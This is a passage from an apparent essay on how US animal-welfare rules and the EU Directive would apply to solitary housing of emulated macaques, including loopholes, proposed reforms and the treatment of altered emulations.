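The scientist's animal care committee could then exempt the macaque "for scientific reasons set forth in the research proposal". Distraction is a scientific reason, and the regulation does not require her to show that it would happen. The exemption could cover the whole plan for the macaque's well-being, including the requirement that it see and hear other monkeys.

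The committee would have to record its reasons and review them at least once a year. The 20 runs would take 60 days even if the scientist did them one after another, so they would end long before the first compulsory review. The veterinarian's 30-day review would not apply, because the exemption was not for health or well-being. USDA officials could ask for the record, but the regulation would not require anyone to publish it.

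A careful committee could still refuse. The guidelines that NIH wrote for its own laboratories would require the scientist to consider giving the macaque company before and after the study, and during parts of it. The macaque should also get extra enrichment while it was alone. The scientist would find it hard to explain why one hour of testing required 23 more hours alone. Other institutions do not have to follow those guidelines.

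#### Under the European wording

If the European Union also deleted "live" from the Directive's definition of the animals it covers, an authority would have to evaluate the project, normally within 40 working days, before it could start. The authority would assess the reason for single housing and weigh the expected harm against the benefits. The scientist would also have to show that she could not use a species other than a primate.

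This test is much harder to pass, but the request still could. The Directive does not define a "scientific" reason. Single housing may last only for the "minimum period necessary", but if the authority accepted that a companion would distract the macaque, it could accept all 30 days as necessary. The scientist would have to maintain some sensory contact, but a sound link to another emulated macaque might be enough.

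The severity rating might not stop her either. A month alone with a sound link falls between the Directive's examples of mild and severe treatment, so the authority might rate it moderate.

Two other safeguards would work badly for emulated animals. The Directive requires projects to use as few animals as possible, but the scientist might count her 20 runs as one animal. The Directive also restricts reusing an animal in a new procedure. One condition is that the animal's well-being has been fully restored, and reloading the saved macaque would appear to meet it every time. For these safeguards to work, the law would need to count each run as a separate use with its own harm.

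She might even argue that she needed no authorisation. The Directive covers procedures that may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as inserting a needle. If she believes software feels nothing, she would conclude her experiment falls below this threshold. The amended law would therefore have to require people to judge the harm as if the macaque were alive.

### Changes that would close the gap

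The scientist's colleagues should not make the final decision. The European Union lets member states give the evaluation to a body outside government only if it has the necessary expertise and no conflict of interest. American law could set the same condition for whoever reviews solitary runs of emulated social animals. The reviewers would need to include somebody who knows how macaques behave and somebody who understands the model.

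Forty working days is a long wait for a three-day run, so scientists would probably ask for blanket approval. Lawmakers could limit the delay by requiring this extra review only when a scientist wants to run a social animal alone.

A time limit would prevent an exemption from expiring before anyone reviewed it. The European annex sets such limits for dogs and cats. No experiment has established a safe limit for macaques. But some adult males seemed depressed soon after moving to single cages, so a limit of a few emulated days would be cautious.

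The exemption's time limit would be easier to enforce for emulated animals than for living ones, because the program could pause automatically when time ran out. The emulated macaque would then not have to wait alone while reviewers decided whether to extend the exemption.

The scientist should also have to prove that she tried alternatives. OLAW advises committees to use pilot studies, and recommends company whenever the study allows it. She could run a pilot in which the macaque had a companion except during the test. If the macaque still performed well enough for her purpose, each full run would require 30 hours alone instead of 720. Similarly, the European annex allows laboratories that house dogs together to confine them separately for a procedure for up to 4 hours at a time.

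Public reporting would let outsiders check whether reviewers applied these tests. European governments must publish an anonymous summary of each authorised project, with its aims, its expected harms and benefits, and the number and types of animals. The Directive does not specifically require the summary to mention single housing. For emulations, the summary should state the number of runs, how many emulated days the animals spent alone and why, and the results of any pilot. The Directive protects confidential information and intellectual property, but these details would reveal little about a company's code.

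With all four changes, reviewers would probably approve keeping the macaque alone only for the daily hour of testing. It would spend the other 23 hours with a companion.

The American housing rules bind research facilities, dealers and exhibitors, so they would not protect an emulation that a private individual runs for fun. Webb (2026) reports in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* that hundreds of fruit-fly demonstrations appeared within about three weeks of the male fly map's release. One puts a simulated fly on the user's desktop, and another connects a fly model to the game Super Mario 64. Webb felt uneasy about them, although he thought the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient.

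Chomanski expects that creating emulations would take too much staff and resources to hide easily, and suggests that monitoring energy use might reveal secret laboratories. Such monitoring could work while emulating a macaque takes a supercomputer, but not if a home computer can ever run one. The law might then have to regulate distributors, for example by requiring them to release emulated macaques only in compatible pairs.

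### Emulations with altered brains

One objection is that a rule based on species would not fit an emulation whose developer had changed its brain. Living animals already raise this problem. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) discusses mice that Kaganovsky and colleagues genetically modified so that much of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus would not develop. The researchers filled the space with organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from human cells. A housing rule would class these animals as mice, but research on ordinary mice may be a poor guide to what they need.

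Developers could change an emulation much more freely. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who write that somebody running a simulated world might directly adjust the psychology of the beings in it. A developer could weaken a macaque's interest in other monkeys or combine circuits from two species.

The objection shows that species cannot be the only test, but species is still a useful presumption. An altered macaque should get the same housing as an ordinary one until its developer shows that its needs have changed. Under European law, authorities already do something similar when they rate the severity of experiments. They consider an animal's genotype as well as its species, and they rate the breeding of genetically altered animals as mild, moderate or severe according to the expected effects.

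Looking calm would not prove that an emulation no longer needs company, because a developer could disable the circuits that make a lonely macaque rock back and forth without affecting whatever makes it distressed. The European Union forbids laboratories to give an animal a drug that stops it showing pain unless the animal also gets adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. A law on emulations should likewise forbid developers to suppress signs of distress unless they have good evidence that they have removed the distress too.

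### The risk of returning to living animals

Strict rules for emulations could also lead scientists to use living macaques instead.

The risk is lower in Europe because of the Directive's preference for methods that do not use live animals. If an emulation gave scientifically satisfactory results, a laboratory could not choose a living macaque just to avoid paperwork. But this safeguard depends on how lawmakers wrote the amendment. If they classed emulations as live animals, an emulation would no longer count as an alternative to a live animal. They should put emulations in a separate category, so that they get housing protection but still count as replacements.

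American law requires scientists to consider alternatives to procedures that may cause an animal pain or distress, but does not always require them to use one. The objection is stronger here because if an emulated macaque needed outside review and a living one needed only the committee's approval, some scientists would choose the living one. Congress could avoid this by applying the four changes to both, and the evidence on living macaques would justify them anyway.

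Complying with the rule need not be expensive. A scientist who gave her emulated macaque a suitable companion would avoid the extra review and pay mainly for the additional computing. An outright ban would be far more likely than the rule to send researchers back to using living animals, and Chomanski warns that it could also create a black market run by unscrupulous people.
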